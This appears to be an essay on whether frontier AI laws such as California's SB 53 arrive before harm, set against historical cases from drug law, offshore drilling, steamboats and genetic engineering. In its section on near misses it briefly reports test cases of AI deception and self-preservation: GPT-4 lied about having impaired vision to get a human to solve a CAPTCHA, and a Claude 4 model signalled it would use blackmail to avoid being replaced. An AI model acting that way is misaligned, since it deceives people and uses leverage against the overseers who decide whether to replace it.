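# Whether AI regulation will break the historical pattern of rules arriving after harm

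## What counts as a rule arriving before harm

Governments wrote much of their safety regulation after disasters. Lawmakers tightened drug approval after the sedative thalidomide had injured thousands of babies in the womb, and regulators rewrote the rules for offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010. AI regulation may be different. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois enacted laws on the most powerful AI models before any AI system had caused a catastrophe. These laws look like pre-harm rules, meaning legal duties enacted before the kind of harm they are meant to prevent has occurred. Whether they qualify depends on what counts as harm and when a law counts as having arrived.

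At least one head of an AI company seems to expect little from governments until a disaster happens. In an interview for NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said an AI chief executive had privately told him that a "Chernobyl-scale disaster" was the most hopeful outcome, because it would push governments to write rules. The remark is second-hand, and Russell did not name the executive or say when they spoke. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reports Russell's view that each executive wants to "disarm" but feels unable to, because competitors would overtake any company that did so alone and its investors would remove its chief. Russell gave that interview in February 2026, when California's law had already been in force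 for some weeks, so the executive's forecast can hold only if it refers to stronger laws.

### What a frontier model is and how it reaches users

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad mass of data so that it can serve many purposes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses "frontier models" for the most capable of these. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so lawmakers mostly use the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. The EU's AI Act sets its default threshold at a tenth of that, 10^25. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its hearing analysis of the bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that the stand-in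 works because AI has progressed mostly through larger training runs. The committee expected it to work less well over time, since more efficient training may let developers build a dangerous model with less computation.

Deployment means putting a model into use. A developer can publish the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, so that anyone can run and alter a copy, or it can keep the weights on its own servers and offer access. It can also admit users in stages, as Anthropic did in 2026. In April the company gave a few selected organisations access to its Mythos model, and on 9 June it released a constrained version, Fable. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) reports that three days later the US government used its export-control authority to bar foreign nationals from Fable, and that Anthropic, unable to tell Americans from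 foreigners, shut off access for everyone. Anthropic could do this because it controlled access to the model, but nobody can shut off copies of a model that others have already downloaded.

A company may also deploy a model internally, using it for its own research before outsiders have access. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties and deals with internal use separately. The distinction matters for timing because the danger of a model evading its developer's control can begin well before public release.

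### Rules that act before harm and remedies that act after it

Lawyers call a rule *ex ante* if it acts before harm and *ex post* if it acts afterwards. Medicine has both kinds. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) contrasts the checks that the US Food and Drug Administration makes before physicians may use a technology with malpractice law, which determines who was at fault after a patient is harmed. The two can interact. Under earlier FDA rules, approval for a device in Class III, the highest-risk class, could protect a company from some liability claims.

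The strongest *ex ante* rule for AI would be a licence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how a government might introduce one in stages. Developers would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs. As models grew more capable, developers would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those already required for nuclear power plants. Eventually, training runs might need advance approval, as rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments do. Compulsory testing is a weaker rule than licensing, and disclosure is weaker still, since a developer that has published its findings remains free to release the model.

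*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) argues against relying only on *ex post* remedies such as liability, civil penalties and recall, because in high-stakes settings a wrong may be hard to detect, legal immunities may limit redress, and a company may have arranged its affairs so that it cannot pay. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that some harms emerge only when a model meets real users and changing data. Even a sophisticated assessment before release will miss these harms, so the law needs a working way to assign responsibility and compensate victims. The two positions are compatible because they concern different harms, and compensation is a poor answer to those that kill many people at once.

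A rule counts as arriving before harm if lawmakers adopted it before the harm occurred, regardless of when it takes effect in each case or whether it can prevent the harm. Drug approval is required before each new drug goes on sale, but legislators strengthened it only after thalidomide, so the stronger rules arrived after harm. A liability statute for AI could pass years before the first injury and so count as arriving before harm, even though its main effect would come after injuries, apart from any caution induced by the fear of a lawsuit.

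### Four dates and the lag

Four dates make it possible to compare one technology with another: the first credible warning (W), the first serious harm (H), the enactment of the rule that addresses it (E), and the first day on which someone can enforce that rule (F). The lag is the time from harm to law. It has two versions,

lag to enactment = E − H

lag to enforceability = F − H,

and a negative value means that the law came first. The interval F − E shows how long a law sat on the books without force, and E − W shows how long lawmakers took to act on the warning.

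The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident 153 days later, on 26 September. It obliges a government to warn others of a radioactive release that might cross its borders. The convention entered into force for the first states to accept it on 27 October, 184 days after the explosion. That was quick, but a credible warning had come in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Counted from that warning, adoption took seven and a half years.

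Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) records that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026, so F − E is 94 days. Had an AI catastrophe struck on 15 November 2025, the lag would have been −47 days to enactment and +47 days to enforceability, and both sides of an argument about whether the law came in time could have cited a correct figure. No catastrophe had occurred by 5 December 2026, so H is still blank and the lag has only an upper bound. The law was then 432 days old and had been in force for 338, so a first catastrophe after that date would put the lag below −432 days to enactment and below −338 days to enforceability. A blank H also can't distinguish between a law that prevented a disaster, a law that happened to precede one, and a law against something that was never going to happen.

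W is the hardest of the four dates to fix. Russell traces the warning that machines might take control to a 1951 lecture by Alan Turing, which would mean that California took 74 years to respond. A legislator would reasonably want a more specific warning. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-design system to reward toxicity, and within six hours it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. Counted from that experiment, the response took about three years, although the system was specialised and not a frontier model.

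### Three grades of harm

The date of the first serious harm depends on how serious a harm has to be, so this section separates three grades. The first is injury to individuals, where AI has helped to defraud, humiliate or hurt people one at a time. The second is a near miss, an incident that showed a hazard was real but caused no deaths or mass damage. The third is mass casualties, the grade that the comparison with Chernobyl refers to. SB 53 sets a numerical threshold for it, defining a "catastrophic risk" as a risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

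AI is at a different point on each grade. Bommasani and colleagues, drawing on an international scientific review by 96 experts, sorted AI's risks by the evidence for them. By June 2025, there was clear and established evidence of harm from scams, sexual imagery made without consent, child sexual abuse material, bias, unreliable output and privacy violations. The evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attack and loss of control was growing but still unclear, and experts disagreed over whether society-wide harm was months or decades away.

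The same law can thus be early by one measure and late by another. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes theft by false pretense if the model acts without meaningful human supervision and the damage exceeds a billion dollars. No such theft had happened when Newsom signed the law in September 2025, so judged by mass damage it was early. But criminals had already used cloned voices to take money from individuals, so judged by individual injury any law on AI fraud passed that month was late. SB 53 does little for those victims anyway, because a person usually directs a voice scam.

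Near misses are the hardest to place. The committee's analysis recounts that GPT-4, an OpenAI model of 2023, tried during testing to hire a human to get past a puzzle that blocks bots, and told the worker that it had impaired vision. In another test, a Claude 4 model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and signalled that it would resort to blackmail. One can object that these situations were staged and belong with the warnings, and that an incident outside the laboratory is stronger evidence. If the tests do count as near misses, then SB 53 also came after its near misses. The law's reporting rules mostly leave out near misses, since three of the four kinds of reportable incident require that harm has occurred. The exception is a model deceiving its developer.

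So a defender of the AI laws can call them early by judging them against mass casualties, while a critic can call them late by judging them against fraud. Neither is wrong, but a verdict on the laws' timing is of little use without the grade of harm it is based on.

### Three tests for breaking the pattern

Even with the grade fixed, "before harm" can be defined more or less strictly. A rule meets the enactment test if lawmakers passed it before the harm. It meets the binding test if it was enforceable by then, which excludes a law that had not yet taken effect. It meets the release test, the most demanding of the three, if it could change a decision to release a model. A rule can be in force for years without meeting that test.

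For mass casualties, SB 53 passes the enactment test and, so far, the binding test. It differs on the release test from its predecessor, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, by the day of release, summaries of their risk assessments, but it sets no standard that the model must meet.

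But SB 53 also obliges a large developer to comply with its own framework. If a company has promised in writing to hold back a model above some level of danger, the law could enforce that promise. Enforcement depends on someone noticing a breach. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom's own verdict that the law "does a little, not enough."

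In the Fable episode, a government cut off access to a frontier model, but it acted three days after the release and under export-control powers, so the episode is not a counterexample to the pattern. Stopping a model before release would need a firmer legal basis than companies' consent. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recommends starting with contracts while legislators write the law, but concedes that a laboratory facing a halt to years of work can withdraw from the contract or move the work to another jurisdiction.

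### Who expects an exception

The case for treating AI as an exception rests on the claim that lawmakers can know enough to act before harm occurs. Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence includes modelling, simulation and historical comparison as well as observed injuries, and that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. Newsom accepted the principle even while vetoing SB 1047, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". *Who Can Say No?* adds that early action is more urgent now because older safeguards dealt with slower technologies that stayed within one country's borders and did damage people could mostly undo.

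The doubters tend to share the wish for early rules but question whether governments will act on it. Taylor (2023), in *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree*, reports that one of them, Russell, complained that the technology sector had held off regulation for so long that officials were "running around like headless chickens." The politics had not obviously improved by October 2026, when one of the researchers often called godfathers of AI urged governments to approach AI as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Rao (2026), in *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future*, noted that the White House showed little interest.

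Others think early rules are a mistake, or at least risky. Newsom objected to SB 1047 partly because a law aimed only at the largest models might give the public a false sense of security while smaller, more specialised ones became just as dangerous. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British policy, warns that overly strict rules in one country could deny its citizens the benefits of AI without much reducing the global risk. It still favours tailored regulation, arguing that doing nothing would leave the country with few tools if harm came.

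Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI*, an essay from before the current generation of models, makes the more fundamental objection that regulating a technology itself is like regulating the wind. With railways, governments regulated the effects of their use, such as rates and worker safety, rather than the tracks and switches, and they did so once the innovators' own rules had begun to infringe on the public interest. The essay relies on the premise that human-like AI was not advancing as fast as people feared, which has held up poorly. Its advice to focus on effects has held up better, and it suits fraud and bias, whose effects anyone can now observe. But if a harm kills thousands of people the first time it happens, waiting for the effect means letting it happen once.

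## How disasters have produced safety rules

In the best-documented cases of safety laws passed after deaths, somebody had usually drafted most of the law before the deaths occurred. The deaths made the law more likely to pass and led to some added clauses, which were sometimes the important ones. The popular account, in which people die, the public is outraged and the legislature acts, leaves out the earlier drafting.

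### From a known hazard to a statute

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard explanation in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviewing Washington officials, congressional staff and lobbyists about health and transport policy. He found three largely separate processes, which he called streams. People notice problems through statistics, complaints or accidents. Specialists work out remedies, often years before anyone asks for them. Political conditions change with elections, appointments and the public mood. A law becomes likely when someone joins the three streams during a short period that Kingdon called a policy window.

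A disaster can create an opportunity to change policy. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article, describes focusing events as sudden, rare and harmful events that can reveal future harms as well as past ones. These events also mobilise people to address the policy failures they expose.

Typically, doctors, engineers or inspectors know of a hazard, and a few of them write a bill or a draft rule. The firms that would pay for it object, and they can delay it for years because few other people are following the issue. After a visible disaster, legislators who had no opinion need to take a position. The stalled proposal is the only detailed text available, so its sponsors add whatever the disaster seems to require and get it passed. A few years later, the public has lost interest, but the firms are still paying to comply. They ask for relief, and a sympathetic administration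 may grant it.

In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to find out why only some of them change political agendas and, eventually, policy. He mainly measured attention, including what witnesses told congressional committees before and after an event. An established community of seismologists and engineers used each new earthquake to argue for safer building. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and discussion after them was mostly about relief money. Because attention comes before legislation, Birkland's results are better evidence of how disasters create opportunities for new rules than of which rules are adopted.

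### The elixir deaths and the 1938 drug law

The American Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let regulators seize adulterated or mislabelled medicines but did not prohibit harmful drugs as such. In the spring of 1933, a few officials and law professors set out to replace it. Cavers, one of the professors, later called the effort "a campaign of attrition" in his history, *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Senator Royal Copeland of New York, who later admitted that he had not read the whole bill beforehand, introduced it on 12 June 1933.

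Cavers gives several reasons why the bill then stalled for more than four years. Every member of the House had food or drug firms in his district. Newspapers earned part of their income from drug advertising, and the *New York Times* seems to have put the bill on its front page only once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. President Roosevelt supported the bill but did not press for it. The Senate passed a weakened version in 1935 and the House passed its own in 1936, but that attempt failed when the House refused, by 190 votes to 70, to let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) police even health-related advertising. The Senate passed the bill again in March 1937, but the House had still not acted by the autumn.

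The drafters had left out a licensing system, the strongest measure they could think of. Cavers writes that licensing would have protected consumers far better, but the fate of the milder bill showed that it "would not have been politically practicable", and he doubted that the science was ready for it. FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's own history, lists what officials wanted from a new law at the time, including food standards, a ban on false therapeutic claims, coverage of cosmetics and medical devices, factory inspection and control of advertising. The list does not include government review of a drug's safety before sale.

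Sulfanilamide was a new and effective drug against streptococcal infections, and doctors had used it safely as a tablet and a powder. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee then decided to sell it as a liquid elixir. The company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison normally used as antifreeze, and the company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance. It sent out 633 shipments, beginning in early September 1937. On 11 October the American Medical Association received reports of deaths from Tulsa, Oklahoma. The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to recovering the elixir, and with others' help they found all but about six of the 240 gallons made. Those six gallons killed more than a hundred people, many of them children with sore throats.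 *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995) counts 105 deaths, though Cavers, writing a year after the disaster, put the toll between 73 and just over 90.

No law required Massengill to test the product for safety. The FDA could seize it only because it was misbranded, since "elixir" implies alcohol and the product contained none. Ballentine points out that if the company had called it a solution, the government would have had no authority to recover it.

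Within weeks Copeland introduced a separate bill that barred a new drug from interstate commerce unless experts generally recognised it as safe or the government had issued a finding that it was not unsafe. The House added a fuller version to the general bill, which Roosevelt signed on 25 June 1938. The enacted clause was less strict than Copeland's. A company had to submit its safety tests, and it could start selling the drug if the government did not object within 60 days, a limit the government could extend to 180.

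*Elixirs, diluents* describes the entire Act as Congress's reaction to the deaths, which overstates their effect. Cavers saw little reason, at any point in those five years, to doubt that some new law would pass, and Ballentine says only that the disaster hastened it. But Cavers also concedes that the disaster might well have happened even if Congress had enacted one of the earlier bills, because none of them required a check before sale. Congress added that requirement because of the disaster, and it later mattered more than any other part of the Act.

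The disaster did not help the rest of the bill. In the first months of 1938, with the deaths still recent, Congress gave control of drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, as the industry had wanted. Apple growers, who resented federal limits on pesticide residues, kept fighting over court review of the FDA's regulations. The public took little interest, and Cavers suspected that few Americans knew there was a new law. The deaths may have moved Congress, but there was no mass campaign for the bill.

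The elixir deaths were also not the first from a new drug. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, reminded people in 1937 that dinitrophenol had been killing and blinding users for some years and still was. Those injuries were scattered over time and place, whereas the elixir killed people within weeks and set off a national search, which is close to what scholars mean by a focusing event. Because dinitrophenol had already harmed people, the date of the first serious harm is debatable even in this case.

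### Thalidomide and the amendments of 1962

In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States as a sedative. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist new to the agency. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) recounts that she read in the *British Medical Journal* that some long-term users had developed peripheral neuritis, a painful and possibly permanent tingling in the hands and feet, and thought this an odd effect for a simple sleeping pill. Merrell blamed poor diet and vitamin deficiency. Kelsey asked for data from the doctors already trying the drug on American patients and found the answers unsatisfactory. Merrell could have sold the drug if she had not responded, so she kept returning the application as incomplete until the company withdrew it in March 1962.

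By then there was a much more serious reason to refuse thalidomide. On 20 November 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz told a medical meeting that he suspected the drug of causing severe malformations in the womb, and its German manufacturer began withdrawing it by the end of the month. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts the number of affected births worldwide at more than 10,000.

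So the 1938 Act came too late to prevent the elixir deaths, 257 days after the first reports of them, but some two decades before thalidomide's victims were born. Ballentine credits it with saving the country from a disaster on the German scale, though much of the credit may belong to Kelsey. Helen Taussig, the American cardiologist who investigated the malformations in Germany, was convinced that the US system would ordinarily have approved the drug. The Act did not require tests on pregnant animals, and a less stubborn examiner could have let the 60 days run out. But Kelsey could delay the drug only because the Act required an application, which the 1906 law had not, and the delay lasted long enough for the evidence to arrive from abroad.

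The Act also left a loophole by allowing the government to exempt drugs that companies supplied to qualified experts for investigation. Merrell used the exemption to distribute more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to over 1,200 physicians, who gave them to about 20,000 patients, according to Tantibanchachai. At least 207 of the patients were pregnant, and 17 later reported babies with deformities. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* reports that when the German firm withdrew the drug, Merrell wrote to only 37 of those doctors. Thalidomide was still close to a near miss for the country as a whole, which avoided thousands of injuries, despite the harm to those 17 families.

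The law that followed had also been proposed already. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had been investigating drug companies over their prices, but his reform bill had stalled. Meanwhile, the press was reporting the facts about thalidomide. *Time* described the malformations in February 1962 and gave the drug's American brand name, and the *New York Times* reported Taussig's findings on page 37 in April. Few readers seem to have noticed. Kefauver's staff saw that the story could help the bill and leaked it to the *Washington Post*, which on 15 July put Kelsey on its front page as the heroine who had kept the drug out. President Kennedy signed the amendments on 10 October, 87 days after that article and 324 days after Lenz's announcement. For the first 237 of those 324 days, the information was public but did not lead to legislation.

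Only some of the amendments' provisions addressed the problems that thalidomide had exposed. *Orphans in the Market* notes that Congress removed most of the provisions meant to lower prices, a main purpose of Kefauver's original bill, and kept those on safety and efficacy. Companies now had to prove that a drug worked, although thalidomide's effectiveness as a sedative had not been in doubt. Two other changes addressed those problems directly. A company had to give the FDA a plan of its clinical trials and keep records of who received the drug, and it could no longer sell a product just because the agency had failed to object in time.

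Some critics see the outcome as a warning against legislating out of fear. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the drug-testing rules of 1938 and 1962 "prime examples of crisis-driven regulatory panic" because they entrenched animal testing, and notes that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice. That is a fair criticism of rodent tests for thalidomide, but it does not apply to the elixir, because Ballentine notes that a few simple animal experiments would have revealed its toxicity. Tantibanchachai adds that the FDA approved an average of 46.2 new single-drug products a year before the 1962 amendments and 15.7 a year in the decade after. The fall shows that the law had a large effect, but the figures do not distinguish useless products kept out from useful ones lost.

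Thalidomide did far more damage in Britain, where it was on sale. The government set up a Committee on the Safety of Drugs and a "yellow card" scheme for doctors to report adverse reactions. *Phenylbutazone (Bute, PBZ, EPZ)* traces both to thalidomide. Companies cooperated with the committee voluntarily. Parliament did not pass the Medicines Act until 1968, and it took effect in 1971, about ten years after the drug was withdrawn. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* says that the tragedy exposed a debate already under way inside the government, but officials had no bill before Parliament to build on. The Act covered only new drugs. Thousands of older ones stayed in use without further review, and the government did not finish checking them until 1990.

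Britain suffered more harm than the United States, which had 17 known victims, but the United States legislated first because a senator there already had a bill.

### Deepwater Horizon

Drug law kept most of what it gained from disasters, but offshore drilling shows more clearly how attention fades. The industry was warned in 1979, when the Ixtoc I well blew out in Mexican waters and leaked for more than nine months, and again in August 2009, when the Montara well blew out off Australia. The American regulator, the Minerals Management Service, policed drilling safety while also earning money from drilling through lease sales and royalties. In June 2009 it proposed requiring operators to run formal safety-management systems. Companies including BP replied that voluntary programmes were enough.

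On 20 April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig. The explosion killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days. The Interior Secretary ordered the break-up of the Minerals Management Service on 19 May, 29 days after the explosion. The break-up finished in October 2011, when leasing and safety enforcement went to separate bureaus.

The stalled proposal on safety management became a final rule on 15 October 2010, 178 days after the blowout. The final rule was stricter than the 2009 draft, which would have required only four elements of the industry's own recommended practice. The final rule required all of them. A day earlier, the department had issued an emergency rule on well casing, cementing and blowout preventers, the stacks of valves that are supposed to seal a well when control is lost. The department had no earlier draft of this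 rule, but because it was an emergency it could skip the usual round of public comment, a shortcut that has no real equivalent in a legislature.

The fuller rule on well control took six years. The department published it on 29 April 2016, with tighter standards for blowout preventers, monitoring of wells from shore and outside verification of equipment. On 15 May 2019, it revised roughly a fifth of the provisions, including by relaxing the rules on monitoring and dropping the requirement that the government approve the organisations that verify equipment. In August 2023, it tightened some of the rules again, including the requirement that a blowout preventer be able to close and seal the well at all times. Each revision came under a new president, and no comparable blowout occurred in American waters between the 2016 rule and the 2023 revision.

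Congress did much less. The House passed a bill on drilling safety and liability on 30 July 2010, by 209 votes to 193, but the Senate never voted on it. Congress left in the statute the $75 million limit on an operator's liability for economic damages, which it had set in 1990 after the Exxon Valdez spill. In 2012 it passed a law directing most of the civil penalties to the Gulf states, but that law concerned restoration rather than drilling.

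One reason is that the Interior Department already had the power to write safety rules and could act alone. Its first response was therefore quick but easy to undo, because a department can rewrite its own rules. The department first loosened the 2016 rule after 1,111 days. By contrast, the requirement to show that a drug is safe before selling it has been in statute since 1938.

### Steamboat boilers

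Many American steamboat disasters occurred before Congress passed a federal safety law. One of the early ones was the explosion of the *Washington* on the Ohio River in 1816. Lindsey's *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note that draws lessons from the period for AI, begins its account with the *Moselle*, whose four boilers burst together at Cincinnati on 25 April 1838, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Congress passed its first Steamboat Act 73 days later, 22 years after the *Washington* exploded.

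The first Act was a poor law because it required inspectors to certify that boilers were safe without defining "safe". Local judges appointed the inspectors and often chose badly, since most people who understood steamboats also had money in them. The second Act came on 30 August 1852, 33 days after the *Henry Clay* was lost on the Hudson while racing a rival, with at least 70 deaths. It listed permitted boiler materials, prescribed a pressure test, and required pilots and engineers to hold licences. A technical code of this kind is unlikely to have been written in 33 days, although Lindsey presents it as a hurried response to the wreck.

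Enforcement remained local. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, with a badly repaired boiler and more than 2,400 people aboard, exploded near Memphis and killed an estimated 1,700 or more. It was the deadliest maritime disaster in the country's history, but Congress did not create a central inspection service with uniform standards until February 1871, almost six years later. Lindsey concludes that rules work once a single body has both expertise and oversight and can adapt them. The death toll was also a weak predictor of how quickly legislation followed. The *Henry Clay* killed about a twenty-fifth as many people, but a law followed some sixty times faster.

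### How long the rules took

The table shows the lag before enactment in the drug and drilling cases, and the status of the relevant proposal when the harm became known. For agency rules, enactment means publication of the final rule.

| Harm and date counted from | Proposal already waiting | Rule | Lag to enactment | Lag to enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir deaths reported, 11 October 1937 | General drug bill, 1,582 days old | US Act of 1938, new-drug section | 257 days | 257 days |
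| Lenz's announcement, 20 November 1961 | Kefauver's bill, 222 days old | US amendments of 1962 | 324 days | 444 days (clinical-trial duties) |
| Lenz's announcement, 20 November 1961 | No bill | British Medicines Act 1968 | 2,531 days | About ten years |
| Deepwater Horizon, 20 April 2010 | Draft rule, 307 days old | Safety-management rule, 2010 | 178 days | 574 days |
| Deepwater Horizon, 20 April 2010 | No published draft | Well control rule, 2016 | 2,201 days | 2,291 days |

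Rules came within a year when a draft already existed and took six or seven years when none did. These five cases were chosen for their fame and cannot prove a pattern. The emergency rule of October 2010 is an exception, and the well control rule may have taken longer than the other drilling rule partly because it was more technical. Still, the contrast is what Kingdon's account would lead us to expect, and it holds between the two drilling rules even though both followed the same disaster.

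Earlier start dates would make the legislators look slower. Counting thalidomide from the first affected births, which Taussig dated to 1959 at the latest, would add roughly two years or more to both lags. Counting from the drug deaths caused by dinitrophenol would add years to the lag in the first row.

### Does most regulation follow disaster?

Scholars treat the claim that most technology regulation follows disaster as a commonplace. In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, Carpenter and Sin describe it as a "meta-narrative" of where regulation comes from, and as the main alternative to the theory that industries capture the process and obtain the rules they want. They trace it back at least to Marver Bernstein and Anthony Downs. The critical events that scholars cite include the Bhopal gas leak, which was sudden,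 and the thalidomide disaster, which unfolded over years, but also Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* and Ralph Nader's writing on car safety. If a book about existing conditions counts as a tragedy, almost any regulation could be said to follow one.

The pattern of rules following disasters involves two claims, one about the share of disasters that lead to a rule and the other about the share of rules that had a disaster behind them. A list of famous cases, including those in this section, measures neither share, because people compile such lists from disasters that did lead to rules. The lists usually omit dinitrophenol, the steamboat explosions of the 1820s, and rules that a legislature adopted quietly before anything went wrong, several of which the next section covers.

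There is also a plain statistical difficulty. Suppose that serious accidents in an industry occur at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and that a rule counts as following a disaster if at least one accident fell in the T years before it. Even if accidents had no influence whatever on lawmaking, the share of rules that "followed" a disaster would be

1 − e^(−λT).

If serious accidents happen at random, once every two years on average, a law passed on any date has a 92 per cent chance of coming within five years after one. Steamboats exploded far more often than that, so a steamboat law passed for any reason would have come soon after an explosion. To show that disasters produce rules, one has to show that rules arrive faster after disasters than they do otherwise.

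The drug bill of the 1930s allows a crude version of that test. It spent 1,582 days in Congress without becoming law before the elixir deaths, then became law 257 days after them. The deaths seem to have sped up the bill, but it might have passed in 1938 anyway, because it had already passed the Senate twice and compromises had settled many of the disputes over it. The new-drug section is better evidence that the deaths had an effect, because no earlier version contained it and the bill's sponsors wrote it in direct response to them.

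*Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen and three colleagues, collects case studies of how governments in the United States, Europe and Japan responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. The responses ranged from major reorganisation to very little, and similar shocks produced different results in different countries. This is evidence against any simple rule that disaster brings law. Because the book selects its cases by crisis, it cannot show what share of regulation came without one. Measuring that share would require starting from a complete list of safety rules in several industries, deciding in advance what counts as a disaster, and then checking whether one preceded each rule.

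The cases suggest that disasters have been especially important for rules that let the state stop a product before it is sold, though the broader claim that most safety rules follow disasters remains a guess. The drafters of the 1933 US food and drug bill fought for five years over labels, seizures and advertising, but left out licensing because they thought it was politically hopeless. A weak form of licensing entered the bill only after a hundred deaths, and it took thalidomide to end the default that a drug could be sold unless the government objected. California's record on AI so far looks similar. SB 53, a disclosure law, passed without a catastrophe, while Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which could have blocked a release.

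## Cases in which rules came before harm

In 1990 the European Community required permission before genetically modified organisms could be sold, although nobody knew of any injury they had caused. American drug reformers had not dared to propose such a requirement for drugs in 1933. Three other well-known rules also came before most or all of the harm they addressed: the 1976 American controls on gene-splicing research, the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, and the 1995 ban on blinding lasers.

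### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. By 1973 they could insert it into bacteria, which then copied it. The usual host was *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. At a research meeting that June, some of these scientists voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to consider the risks. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), a letter to *Science* from Paul Berg of Stanford and ten other biologists, asked scientists everywhere to pause two types of experiment. One might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The letter conceded that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.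 Its signatories had no authority to enforce the pause, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that scientists universally observed it, despite many protests.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end a voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg et al., 1975) reports that they agreed most of the work could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk, on a scale of four levels. The precautions ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind air locks and showering on the way out. Riskier work also required weakened bacteria that could barely multiply outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits, such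 as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The participants wanted strict precautions at first and expected to relax them as evidence came in.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines, which it applied to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors from 23 June 1976 (NIH, 1976). Sources disagree about whether private laboratories had to follow them. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says that federal agencies compelled them to comply. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, says that most companies chose to. Johnson is probably right, because a 1980 Senate bill would have required companies to notify the government of such work, which would have been odd if agencies already controlled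 it. That bill failed, as had at least twelve others between 1976 and 1979. The guidelines therefore bound scientists who took federal money but were voluntary for everyone else, so they are only partly a case of rules coming before harm.

### Modified organisms in Europe

The Asilomar statement had also warned of serious problems once industry and agriculture used the technique on a large scale. Europe legislated against that danger fifteen years later. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990) starts from the principle of preventive action and notes that living organisms can reproduce, cross frontiers and do irreversible damage. It was also meant to stop member states from dividing the common market with different rules, and this commercial purpose may have given governments that worried little about safety a reason to support it.

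Under the directive, anyone who wanted to release a modified organism, even in a field trial, had to send the national authority a technical file and a risk assessment. The authority had 90 days to reply, and the release could go ahead only with its written consent, whereas under the American drug law of 1938 silence had counted as permission. Researchers were to reduce containment in steps, taking each step only if the results of the previous one justified it. A manufacturer or importer needed further consent to sell a product, and if another member state objected and the national authorities could not agree, the decision moved to the European level. The directive therefore bound industry and passes the release test.

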